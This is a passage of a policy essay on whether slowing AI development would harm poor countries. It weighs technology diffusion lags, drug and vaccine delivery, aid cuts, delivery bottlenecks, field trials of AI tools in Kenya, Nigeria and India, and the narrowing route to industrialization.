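Tabarrok's point about incentives doesn't easily apply to AI either. The FDA takes the blame when a drug hurts people and earns nothing from its sales. An AI company that decides for itself when to release a model earns money by releasing it and loses customers by waiting, so it is probably biased towards haste. If governments gave an agency the power to approve frontier AI, its officials might well become too cautious, for the reasons Schmidt gave.

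The lesson from drug approval, that delay can cause deaths that go unnoticed, applies best to finished AI products, such as programs that read X-rays, because hospitals can test them before using them and switch them off if they fail.

### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Andreessen called a slowdown that leads to deaths a form of murder. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* makes a milder charge against opponents of the rice, citing the figure of 1.4 million life-years. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or extreme indifference to whether people die, but supporters of a slowdown want to prevent deaths, even if they are wrong about how.

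A slowdown is hard to classify as either killing or letting die. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has at most let people die, and few would blame her. A government that orders scientists to stop does something more serious, because it prevents other people from helping. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, many people would say the gunman killed the patient.

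But the surgeon's operation endangers nobody else. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers who can save five people from the tide only by driving over someone trapped on the road. She thought they must not do it. Someone who blocked their way would be protecting the person on the road, and it would be odd to call that killing the five. AI imposes a risk rather than certain death, though, and most people accept that ambulances speed despite some risk to pedestrians. So whether it is right to stop the rescuers depends on how dangerous their driving is, and for AI that is the factual question in premise 5.

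The distinction between killing and letting die may seem irrelevant to the person who dies. If someone dies of cancer but would have lived had a cure come a year earlier, the slowdown harmed them in the ordinary sense that it left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is a strong reply, so supporters of a slowdown should count such deaths in full. But the same reasoning applies to people killed by AI. And if killing is worse than letting die, that is a stronger objection to the people who build a lethal AI than to those who delay a useful one.

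## How long do new technologies take to reach poor countries?

Delaying a cure harms a patient only if the cure would otherwise have reached them in time. For people in poor countries, that depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its wide use in a given country. Over the past two centuries the lag has usually been decades, though it has been much shorter for a few recent inventions.

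### Two centuries of lags

The standard measurements come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships and telegraphs to the internet, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records rarely show when a technology first arrived in a country, so the economists Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew later. Use climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If a country's fleet of steam and motor ships is still growing steeply when America's has levelled off, that country probably started later. In their 2008 draft, they date the adoption of these ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method often fails when the data are noisy or start too late, and about a third of the country-technology pairs gave no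 usable date.

The 45-year average lag is measured from a technology's invention rather than its first use, and it includes rich countries. Sub-Saharan Africa's lag was longer than the average by 10 years for the telephone, 22 for passenger aviation and 30 for the telegraph. But lags have shrunk steadily. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average country's lag was about four years shorter, and for the newest technologies in the draft, Africa waited only a year or two longer than average.

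A short lag can be misleading, because a country counts as having adopted the computer even if very few people there use one. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore measures both when countries adopt a technology and how intensively they use it, covering 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 130 years for mechanical cotton spindles, 36 for cars, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. Lags fell faster outside the West than in it.

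The gap in intensity of use, however, has widened. Comin and Mestieri's trend line implies that non-Western countries use an invention from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, but an invention from 1970 only 26% as intensively. These figures allow for differences in national income, so the gap in use per person is even wider. In their model, differences in how technology spread account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. This means that rich countries gained more from the technologies, not that poor countries gained nothing.

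Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026). Solar power had an average lag of 56 years, longer than electricity's, presumably because solar panels were too expensive for most uses until recently. 3G mobile networks took 7 years and 4G took 2. They also found that the gap in intensity has begun to close for mobile networks, with developing countries at 135% of the rich-country level for 4G. But that figure counts everyone within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are still offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

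We can learn little about medicine in the poorest countries from these data, and more from individual cases. The only medical technologies in the data are kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery, and Comin and Mestieri had usable estimates for at most 24 countries.

### Vaccines, HIV drugs and phones

Hib is a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia in small children. American regulators approved the first modern vaccine against it in 1987, and the disease nearly disappeared from rich countries during the 1990s. In 2000 it still killed roughly 370,000 children worldwide, nearly all of them in poorer countries. That year donors and UN agencies launched Gavi, an alliance that pools money to buy vaccines for the poorest countries. The last of the 73 countries it supported introduced the Hib vaccine in 2014, 27 years after the American approval.

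The vaccine against pneumococcus, another cause of pneumonia, spread faster. It reached American children in 2000. Donors later set aside $1.5 billion to top up the price for companies that agreed to supply poor countries for no more than $3.50 a dose, when the American price was about $100. Nicaragua began using an improved version in December 2010, ten months after the United States approved it. The economist Michael Kremer and colleagues found that coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for this vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, for which donors had made no such commitment.

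HIV treatment shows that price matters a great deal, and that even a large price cut may not be enough. In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half within a year. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, which was possible because India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves. Yet at the end of 2002, only about 50,000 of the roughly four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it, because most could not afford even $350.

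The number of Africans on HIV treatment rose once the Global Fund, an international financing body founded in 2002, and PEPFAR, an American programme announced in 2003, began paying for it. By the end of 2010 about five million were on treatment. Access also depended on politics. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government held back treatment. Harvard researchers later estimated that this led to more than 330,000 deaths.

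COVID-19 vaccines reached poor countries quickly but in small quantities. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, and Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines jointly, 11 weeks later. But rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply, and in the spring of 2021 India, whose factories COVAX relied on, held back exports to fight its own epidemic. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. The lag was under three months for the first shipment but well over a year for wide use, and many poor countries never reached high coverage.

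The fastest case so far is lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received it became infected. The United States approved it for prevention in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia five months later.

This was quick because much of the work happened before approval. In 2024 Gilead, the manufacturer, licensed six companies to make generic versions for 120 countries. The Global Fund then agreed to buy enough of Gilead's own product for up to two million people over three years, and more African countries were due to start in 2026. Generic makers have promised a price of about $40 a year from 2027, compared with an American list price of more than $28,000. Still, two million people over three years is small compared with the 1.3 million who catch HIV every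 year. The licences also exclude Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although people there took part in a trial of the drug.

Mobile phones spread without donors having to organise it. Sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions for every 100 people in 2000 and more than 40 in 2010. Handsets became cheap, customers could buy airtime in tiny amounts, and companies could make money from poor customers without running a cable to each house. People could also use phones without help from trained staff such as nurses. Even so, Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average country used mobile phones only about half as intensively as Western countries did.

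### Who uses AI now

A chatbot spreads more like a phone service than a drug because anyone with an internet connection can use it on the day of its release. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries.

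That comparison makes AI look more evenly spread than it is. About three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so even with half the traffic, they use AI much less per person than rich countries do. Their share doesn't seem to have grown since. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) put it at more than 40% in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam.

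By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, according to the *World Development Report*. The figure was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so fewer than one in 500 people there were using ChatGPT.

AI companies' own data show a similar divide. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI (products that produce text, images or code) in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, a loose term for mostly poorer countries. In Microsoft's report for early 2026, the figures were 27.5% and 15.4%. The gap in percentage points grew, but use rose at a fairly similar rate in both groups. Microsoft starts from activity on its own products and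 adjusts for the devices people use in each country, so its estimates are probably least reliable where few people own a computer.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* showed that Singapore used Claude, the company's AI model, 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. The average working-age Singaporean therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. Anthropic's next report found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* then found that the top 20 countries' share of use per person had risen from 45% to 48%. These figures cover only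 Claude, which is popular with programmers, so they probably overstate the divide in AI use generally.

People can also use AI without gaining much from it. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework made up the largest share of Claude use in the poorest countries. That may well help students, but it will take years to raise anyone's income. About 23% of formal firms in India, which employ a minority of the country's workers, use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. The World Bank finds a wider gap for advanced uses.

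People have gained access to earlier technologies well before using them productively. Electric motors made factories much more productive only after owners redesigned their buildings, which took decades even in rich countries. The *World Development Report* is optimistic about AI but acknowledges that firm evidence of faster growth or better public services on a large scale is hard to find.

### When a year's delay costs a year

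A long lag before inventions reach poor countries doesn't prove that a slowdown would do little harm to the poor, though supporters of a slowdown sometimes make this argument. A vaccine that always takes fifteen years to reach Niger still arrives a year later if scientists invent it a year later, and the same would be true if it took fifty.

How much a research slowdown delays a new technology's arrival in a poor country depends on when that country can use it. Suppose scientists finish a drug in year T, companies need d years to make and ship it, and a country has the money and clinics to use it from year R. The drug then arrives in year T + d or year R, whichever is later. A one-year slowdown in research delays its arrival by a full year if T + d is later, but not at all if R is later by a year or more.

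A lack of funding delayed the Hib vaccine in most of Gavi's countries. If scientists had finished it in 1988 instead of 1987, those countries would probably have received it at about the same time, because nobody was going to pay for it before 2000. For lenacapavir, by contrast, buyers and licences were ready, so another year of research would have delayed the drug's arrival in Eswatini by about a year.

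HIV treatment is harder to classify. Effective drugs became available in 1996, and campaigners' demands for access to them helped bring about the Global Fund and PEPFAR. If the drugs had been developed a year later, the funding might also have come later, though probably by less than a year.

Generics, pooled purchasing and subsidies have therefore strengthened the argument that slowing AI harms poor countries by delaying new technologies. When nobody would pay to deliver a new drug to Zambia, its invention date hardly mattered there. Now that a drug can arrive within months, slower research would delay it almost as much for Zambians as for Americans. If lags keep shrinking, the argument will become stronger still.

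A believer in fast progress could also argue that AI would bring R forward. It might design vaccines that need no refrigeration, or make a country rich enough to pay for its own clinics. If so, slowing AI would postpone both R and T, and the poor would lose the full year. This is the best reply to arguments based on the history of Hib, but it is speculative. The use of ChatGPT in low-income countries shows that even a free product that needs no shipping can spread slowly among people who lack electricity, a connection or a suitable phone. Present-day AI hasn't removed those obstacles, though a much more capable system might.

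The length of a fixed lag affects whom a slowdown harms. If the lag is 40 years, a slowdown now would harm people who fall ill 40 years from now, many of whom haven't been born yet. On a person-affecting view, the harm from delay therefore shrinks as the lag grows. An impersonal view counts these later patients in full, along with the generations that extinction would prevent.

### Adding a lag to the risk

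A lag matters more when there is a risk of catastrophe, because the danger reaches a poor country at once and the benefits don't. Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, can be extended to cover this. Suppose a failed launch kills everyone immediately, but a successful one starts to lengthen lives in a particular country only L years later. People there keep dying at the old rate in the meantime. If they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and G years left from the day the treatment arrives, launching gives them more expected years than never launching as long as the risk is below:

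1 − 40 / (40 + e^(−L/40) · (G − 40))

The term e^(−L/40) is the chance of living until the treatment arrives, which is 61% if the lag is 20 years and 37% if it is 40. The limits in the table come from adding the lag to Bostrom's model and are not his own figures.

| Lag before the benefits arrive | Limit if 40 years left become 60 | Limit if they become 100 | Limit if they become 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
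| None | 33% | 60% | 97% |
| 10 years | 28% | 54% | 96% |
| 20 years | 23% | 48% | 95% |
| 40 years | 16% | 36% | 93% |

The lag matters a lot if superintelligence brings only modest gains. A launch that carries a 30% risk but would raise everyone's remaining years from 40 to 60 is a good bet for someone in Lyon who gets the treatment immediately, and a bad one for someone in Niger who gets it 20 years later. If the treatment gives people another 1,400 years, the lag hardly matters, because even a 37% chance of living to receive it is worth far more than 40 ordinary years. So an advocate of speed who admits that the poor will wait decades can still argue that the poor should want a launch, but only by assuming an enormous gain in lifespan.

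Assuming a constant death rate exaggerates the effect on young people, most of whom would survive a 20-year wait. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the limit for the modest gain would stay at 33% for any lag shorter than 40 years and then drop to zero.

The effect is much larger for people who are already very ill. Someone who has five years left on average, and would gain another 20 from treatment, should accept a risk of up to 80% if the treatment comes at once. With a lag of 20 years, the limit falls to 7%, because they will almost certainly die before the treatment reaches them. The delay argument appeals most strongly to patients who can't wait, but those patients have little to gain from faster AI development if they live in a country with a long lag.

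The lag also affects the best time to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person who has 40 years left to live and would have 60 after treatment should want to wait about 20 years with no lag, 23 years with a 20-year lag, and 27 years with a 40-year lag. The changes are small, as they were for a gain of 1,400 years.

Suppose instead that the country's own readiness determines when the treatment arrives. A village in Niger might not get it for 20 years, however early the launch. If the risk is falling, a launch in year 5 exposes the villagers to a higher risk than one in year 20 without bringing them the treatment any sooner. They should then want developers to wait at least until the treatment could reach them.

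## Are people poor and sick for want of inventions or for want of delivery?

Causes of death give a first indication of whether poor countries lack inventions or the delivery of existing ones. Almost half of the 4.9 million children who died before age five in 2024 were less than a month old. WHO attributes 36% of newborn deaths to premature birth and 21% to complications during labour. Among children who survived their first month, malaria accounted for 17% of deaths, pneumonia for 16% and diarrhoea for 12%, according to UNICEF. Medicine already has effective remedies for all of these conditions.

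The share of child deaths that existing remedies could prevent depends on the level of care assumed. WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) gives a worldwide rate of 37.4 deaths per 1,000 births. The rate in sub-Saharan Africa is 71.6, nearly 14 times that of Europe and Northern America. If every country had the European and Northern American rate of about 5 per 1,000, roughly 86% of child deaths would not happen. But hospitals in those regions keep premature babies alive with ventilators and specialist nurses, which a rural district in Niger can't easily provide.

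Simple care would achieve less, but still a lot. *Expanding the population coverage of evidence–based interventions with community health workers*, a 2017 modelling study, estimated that deaths of mothers and young children, including stillbirths, would be about 32% lower in 2020 if health workers with basic training brought proven measures to 90% of the people who needed them. For Bangladesh, *Predicting the potential impact of scaling up four pneumonia interventions* estimates that 90% coverage would leave about 1,400 child deaths from pneumonia in 2030, instead of about 5,300.

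Both studies assume a level of coverage and calculate its effect on deaths. They don't explain how a country at war would reach 90% coverage. Countries with conflict or very weak governments have a quarter of the world's births and half of its child deaths.

### The aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration suspended most American foreign aid, and in March it announced that it was cancelling 83% of programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency. This large and sudden cut reduced delivery without changing what medicine could do.

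The best-known forecast of the result comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, published in The Lancet. They compared death rates in 133 countries between 2001 and 2021 at different levels of USAID funding per person, adjusting for income, sanitation, health staff and other differences. The highest level of funding was associated with 15% lower mortality overall and 32% lower mortality among children under five. They then projected 14 million more deaths by 2030 if funding were cut by 83% in 2025 and fell to zero from 2026 than if it stayed at its 2023 level, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 19.7 million.

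The method can't rule out that USAID spent more in places where health was improving for other reasons. Reassuringly, Cavalcanti and colleagues found no significant link between USAID funding and deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect. But they estimate that USAID prevented 92 million deaths in 21 years. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calculates that this would be 58% of all the deaths the world avoided through falling death rates, after allowing for an ageing population. It is hard to believe that one agency did that much. A later forecast from the same institutions covers cuts by every donor, and its main scenario has only 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030. Its severe scenario has nearly 23 million, the figure in the headline of CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*.

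The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank in Washington, used simpler arithmetic. It divided the fall in American health aid by $3,457 and the fall in humanitarian aid by $17,837, its rough estimates of the cost of saving one life with each kind of aid. This gave an estimate of 500,000 to 1 million additional deaths in 2025.

When fuller accounts appeared in April 2026, the Center for Global Development concluded that the death toll for that fiscal year was probably much lower than it had forecast, except perhaps in humanitarian crises. USAID's spending had fallen by 23% and its new commitments by 43%. As many as 3.7 million people may have lost their HIV drugs early in 2025, but coverage had returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of September. Officials had protected the supply of drugs but cut staff by 22% and carried out 14 million fewer HIV tests, so some of the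 deaths may come later.

Nobody has counted the deaths caused by the USAID cuts, partly because the cuts eliminated the jobs of many workers who recorded deaths. *What to know about USAID* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Associated Press reporters documented deaths linked to the cuts in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia, although the American government says there have been none. There is enough evidence to say that many people died, but not to say how many. They went without food, drugs and care that already existed.

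### When every step has to work

A delivery bottleneck is a lack of staff, money, infrastructure or political will that stops a known remedy from reaching people. Suppose that 1,000 children in a poor district fall ill. An effective treatment exists for 80% of them. The health ministry has bought enough for half of those, the treatment gets to the clinic 80% of the time, the health worker prescribes it correctly 60% of the time, and 70% of families complete the course. If these chances are independent, the number of children cured is:

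1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 134

| Change | Children cured |
|---|---|
| None | 134 |
| A treatment exists for every child | 168 |
| The ministry buys enough for everyone | 269 |
| Health workers always prescribe correctly | 224 |
| All four delivery steps always work | 800 |

In the poor district, inventing every missing treatment would cure 34 more children, while buying enough of the existing ones would cure 135 more. In a rich district where each of the four delivery steps works 95% of the time, the same inventions would cure 163 more. So the poor district gains about a fifth as much from the same research, even if nobody deliberately withholds anything from it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer called production in which every step must work "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

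Bottlenecks limit speed as well. If AI makes a share s of a process k times as fast, the time the whole process takes falls to this fraction of what it was:

(1 − s) + s / k

A vaccine might need three years of laboratory work, seven years of trials and manufacturing, and five years to reach villages. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the whole process would still take twelve years instead of fifteen.

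The argument is weaker where technology lets people get round a bottleneck. Drones in Rwanda have flown blood over bad roads to hospitals, and mobile phones spread across Africa without telephone lines. The argument also doesn't apply to a disease with no treatment, because more money for clinics won't cure anybody.

### What Amodei expects of intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes his own version of the bottleneck argument, asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Progress could be held back because cells and clinical trials take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and habits restrict what people do, and physical laws can't be broken. He expects a very capable AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, but not all of them.

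He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He is less confident about poverty, because economies are so complex and depend so heavily on what people will accept, and he gives corruption as one example. But he thinks roughly half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He points to smallpox, which vaccination campaigns eradicated in the 1970s, as evidence that poor countries can receive health measures quickly when somebody organises the delivery.

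Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. China averaged about 10% in its best decades. Amodei presents 20% as a goal rather than a forecast.

Amodei remains optimistic about medicine in his later essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticises wealthy people in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as useless, and says that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, have saved tens of millions of lives. PEPFAR did this mostly by paying for and delivering drugs that companies had already invented.

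### Inventions that make delivery easier

Some inventions save lives even where delivery is poor, because they depend on it less. In the worked example, a single-dose treatment that needed no refrigerator might always reach the clinic and be completed. If so, it would cure 240 children instead of 134, with no extra money or staff.

Oral rehydration is the classic case. Diarrhoea kills by dehydration, and the standard treatment used to be a drip, which needs sterile fluid and someone trained to insert it. In 1971 the Indian doctor Dilip Mahalanabis ran short of drips in a camp for refugees from the war in Bangladesh, and gave patients a drink of water, sugar and salt. The death rate fell from about 30% to under 4%. The drink let mothers do at home much of what had needed a nurse.

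Diarrhoea still kills about 300,000 children a year, and fewer than half of the children who have it get oral rehydration solution. To find out why, Zachary Wagner and colleagues sent actors posing as fathers of sick children to more than 2,000 health providers in India. Shortages accounted for only 6% of the failures to prescribe the solution, while providers' belief that patients didn't want it accounted for 42%. The invention removed the need for a nurse, but its use still depends partly on what providers think patients want, which neither more factories nor more research on diarrhoea would change.

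Malaria vaccines reach children through the clinics that already give other vaccines. WHO first recommended one, RTS,S, in 2021, and allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026) reports that it is beginning to produce measurable results. In the pilot programme in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, deaths fell by 13% among children old enough to receive it. The vaccine also reached many children who still did not sleep under a mosquito net despite years of handing out nets.

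Lenacapavir, an HIV-prevention injection that lasts six months, solves a problem at the last step of delivery, when people have a drug but don't take it regularly. A daily pill already gave good protection to people who took it. But in the trial in South Africa and Uganda, most of the young women given daily pills did not take them regularly, and the group given pills caught HIV at a rate not clearly lower than researchers expected without any drug. None of the women given the injection caught HIV.

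Old remedies can also stop working. WHO lists drug resistance and invasive mosquitoes among the threats to malaria control, alongside conflict and climate shocks. Even a country with perfect delivery would still need new drugs and insecticides to keep its death rate from rising.

Malaria can also return because control lapses. Botswana's recorded cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026), and President Duma Boko called this a reminder of what happens when prevention and surveillance are not kept up. Burkina Faso's recorded malaria deaths fell by 44% in the same year, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Rainfall also affects such figures, so a single year's change is weak evidence about either country's programme.

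Over longer periods, new knowledge has mattered a great deal. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. People were living longer at the same level of national income, thanks to vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and better hygiene. Somebody had to deliver those too, so his estimate doesn't separate invention from delivery. But it does show that new medicine can help poor countries before they become rich.

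AI can now contribute to such inventions. As of late 2026, it has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. In biology it proposes molecules, plans experiments and predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, AlphaFold, helped Oxford researchers work out the structure of a malaria protein they wanted to use in a vaccine, but they still had to make the vaccine and test it in people. AI has sped up discovery far more than it has sped up trials, manufacturing or the training of nurses.

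### Advice for clinicians, shopkeepers, pupils and farmers

AI might also carry out one of the steps in delivery itself, by giving expert advice where experts are scarce. If it raised correct prescribing from 60% to 80% in the worked example, 179 children would be cured instead of 134. Researchers have begun to test such tools in poor countries, with mixed results.

The largest clinical study took place at Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI and Penda followed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in 2025. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a possibly serious mistake. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved,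 and Penda had to coach them to respond.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. Penda is also a favourable setting for the tool, with electronic records, electricity and staff on duty.

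A study in Nigeria casts some doubt on reviews of written records, because advice from a language model may have improved health workers' notes more than their care. Jason Abaluck and colleagues had health workers at two clinics draft a plan for each patient and then revise it after advice from the model. Doctors who read the notes later preferred the revised plans. But doctors who examined the same patients on the spot saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the number of illnesses found.

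Written tests give more impressive results. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors with access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 71% on diagnostic cases, compared with 43% for doctors using their usual sources. Such a test doesn't measure whether patients can afford the drugs they need. Evidence of how AI affects patients is scarce everywhere. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

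Better advice can even harm people who are badly placed to use it. In an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested an AI mentor on WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%, perhaps partly because they asked about harder problems. This is discouraging for anyone who expects cheap advice to help the poorest most, though it comes from one experiment with an early model.

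A World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, was more encouraging. For six weeks in 2024, secondary pupils used a chatbot, with teachers' guidance, in after-school English sessions. Their scores on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil ahead of about another 12% of the class. The gain in English alone was somewhat smaller. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra teaching.

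The biggest project used text messages rather than a chatbot. In 2025 the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers who sow during a false start to the rains can lose their seed. The evidence that such forecasts change what farmers do comes from an earlier randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages in Telangana, which used a forecast made without modern AI. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had thought planted 22% less land and put more effort into other work. AI made these forecasts more accurate and much cheaper to produce, but the government could reach the farmers because it already had their phone numbers.

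None of these tools needed a model that would count as frontier AI in late 2026. Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Kenyan mentor and the Nigerian tutor used GPT-4, released in March 2023. The monsoon forecasts combined weather models far smaller than a leading chatbot. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes and handle Hausa or Swahili better, so faster progress would have some value here. But the trials give little reason to think the model limited the results. The coaching at Penda and the shopkeepers' ability to act on advice also mattered.

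### A decade instead of a century

The World Bank (2026) offers the most hopeful official view, that AI could help poorer countries make a century's progress in a decade. Its optimism rests mainly on what it calls small AI, meaning cheap, task-specific tools that work on basic phones and weak connections. These tools can provide expertise to people who will not see a specialist or an agricultural adviser, and poor countries can use them without building large models or data centres.

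The visible gains in public services so far come largely from predictive AI, according to the World Bank. Predictive AI estimates one thing, such as rainfall or the chance that an X-ray shows tuberculosis, and is older and simpler than the systems that people want to slow down.

The claim about a decade holds only if governments act swiftly to close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and the quality of institutions. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. AI tools also need data in local languages and officials who can tell which pilot projects work. Where these things are missing, the World Bank expects AI's effect on growth to be slow to appear, and it describes putting them in place as a slow and continuous process.

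That makes the claim much less bold than it sounds. A country that had built reliable power, good schools and honest institutions would already have done much of the century's work. AI might help with some of it, such as finding tax evasion or planning power lines, but the government would still have to collect the tax and pay for the lines. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. If they succeed, many more people will be able to charge a phone and use it to get advice, and many more clinics will be able to keep vaccines cold.

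## Could faster AI close off the usual route out of poverty?

The delay argument is mainly about poor people as patients and customers waiting for AI's benefits, but they are also workers. Most poor countries that have grown much richer did so by selling the products of cheap labour. If AI makes that labour less valuable, faster progress could leave some of the people with the lowest incomes poorer, even without an AI catastrophe.

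### From rice to factories to call centres

The usual route begins when people leave small farms for factories that make clothes, shoes or toys. An extra worker adds little on a small farm, but the same person can produce far more in a day sewing shirts, even with little schooling. Exporting to Europe and America lets factories keep hiring when they would otherwise soon run out of customers among their poor neighbours. Once factories have hired most of the spare labour, employers have to compete for workers, which raises wages on farms as well as in factories.

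Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its natural strength was growing rice, as Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) recount in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. The government chose industry instead, because no country had become rich by growing rice. Export factories brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and technical knowledge, and companies moved on from simple goods to goods that were harder to make. Incomes per person in much of East Asia multiplied several times over.

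Cheap telephone and internet links later let countries sell office work in the same way. India exports software and back-office services, and the Philippines runs call centres for foreign companies. The World Bank estimates that Philippine outsourcing employs about 1.3 million people, while the industry's own association counted 1.82 million at the end of 2024. These jobs usually require good English and some higher education, so they rarely go to the poorest people. The poorest gain mainly when call-centre workers send money home or spend it locally.

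### Factory jobs peak earlier

As a country grows richer, the share of its workers in factories first rises and then falls. Using data from 42 countries between the 1950s and 2012, *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015) found that countries since 1990 have reached their peak share at about a third of the earlier income level, and that the peak itself is lower. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, the share peaked when income per person was about $14,000 a year in 1990 prices. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at about $700.

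The $700 figure is rough, because Rodrik found each country's peak by looking at its graph, and a share that has fallen can rise again. Using data up to 2018, Hagen Kruse and colleagues later found that factory employment was recovering in several African countries, though mostly in small informal firms. In Rodrik's data, Asia had largely escaped the decline.

Low-skilled workers bore almost all of the loss. In 40 mostly rich countries, manufacturing's share of low-skilled jobs fell by four percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of high-skilled jobs rose slightly.

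In rich countries, better machines explain much of the decline. Rodrik argues that trade probably mattered more in poor ones. A small country sells at the world price and can usually find buyers for whatever it makes, so better machines at home should create factory jobs there. In Rodrik's model, whether factory employment grows depends on whether this sum is positive:

p + m − n

Here p is the yearly change in the world price of factory goods relative to other goods, m is productivity growth in the country's factories, and n is productivity growth in the rest of its economy. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in Ethiopia's factories and by 1% elsewhere in its economy. If world prices for factory goods fall by 1% a year relative to other goods, the sum is plus one and the factories hire. If they fall by 3% a year, the sum is minus one and the factories shed workers, even though their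 productivity is still rising.

AI could therefore cost Ethiopia factory jobs even if no Ethiopian company used it, because robots in Germany or China would make the same goods more cheaply. But the route was already narrowing in Rodrik's data, which end in 2012, long before generative AI. Slowing AI would not bring back the jobs that poor countries have lost to Asian competitors.

### A country that owns only labour

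Korinek and Stiglitz show how an invention can make the world richer and a poor country poorer. In their simplest model, world output Y comes from capital K, which includes machines and specialist skills, and from unskilled labour L:

Y = K^α · L^(1−α)

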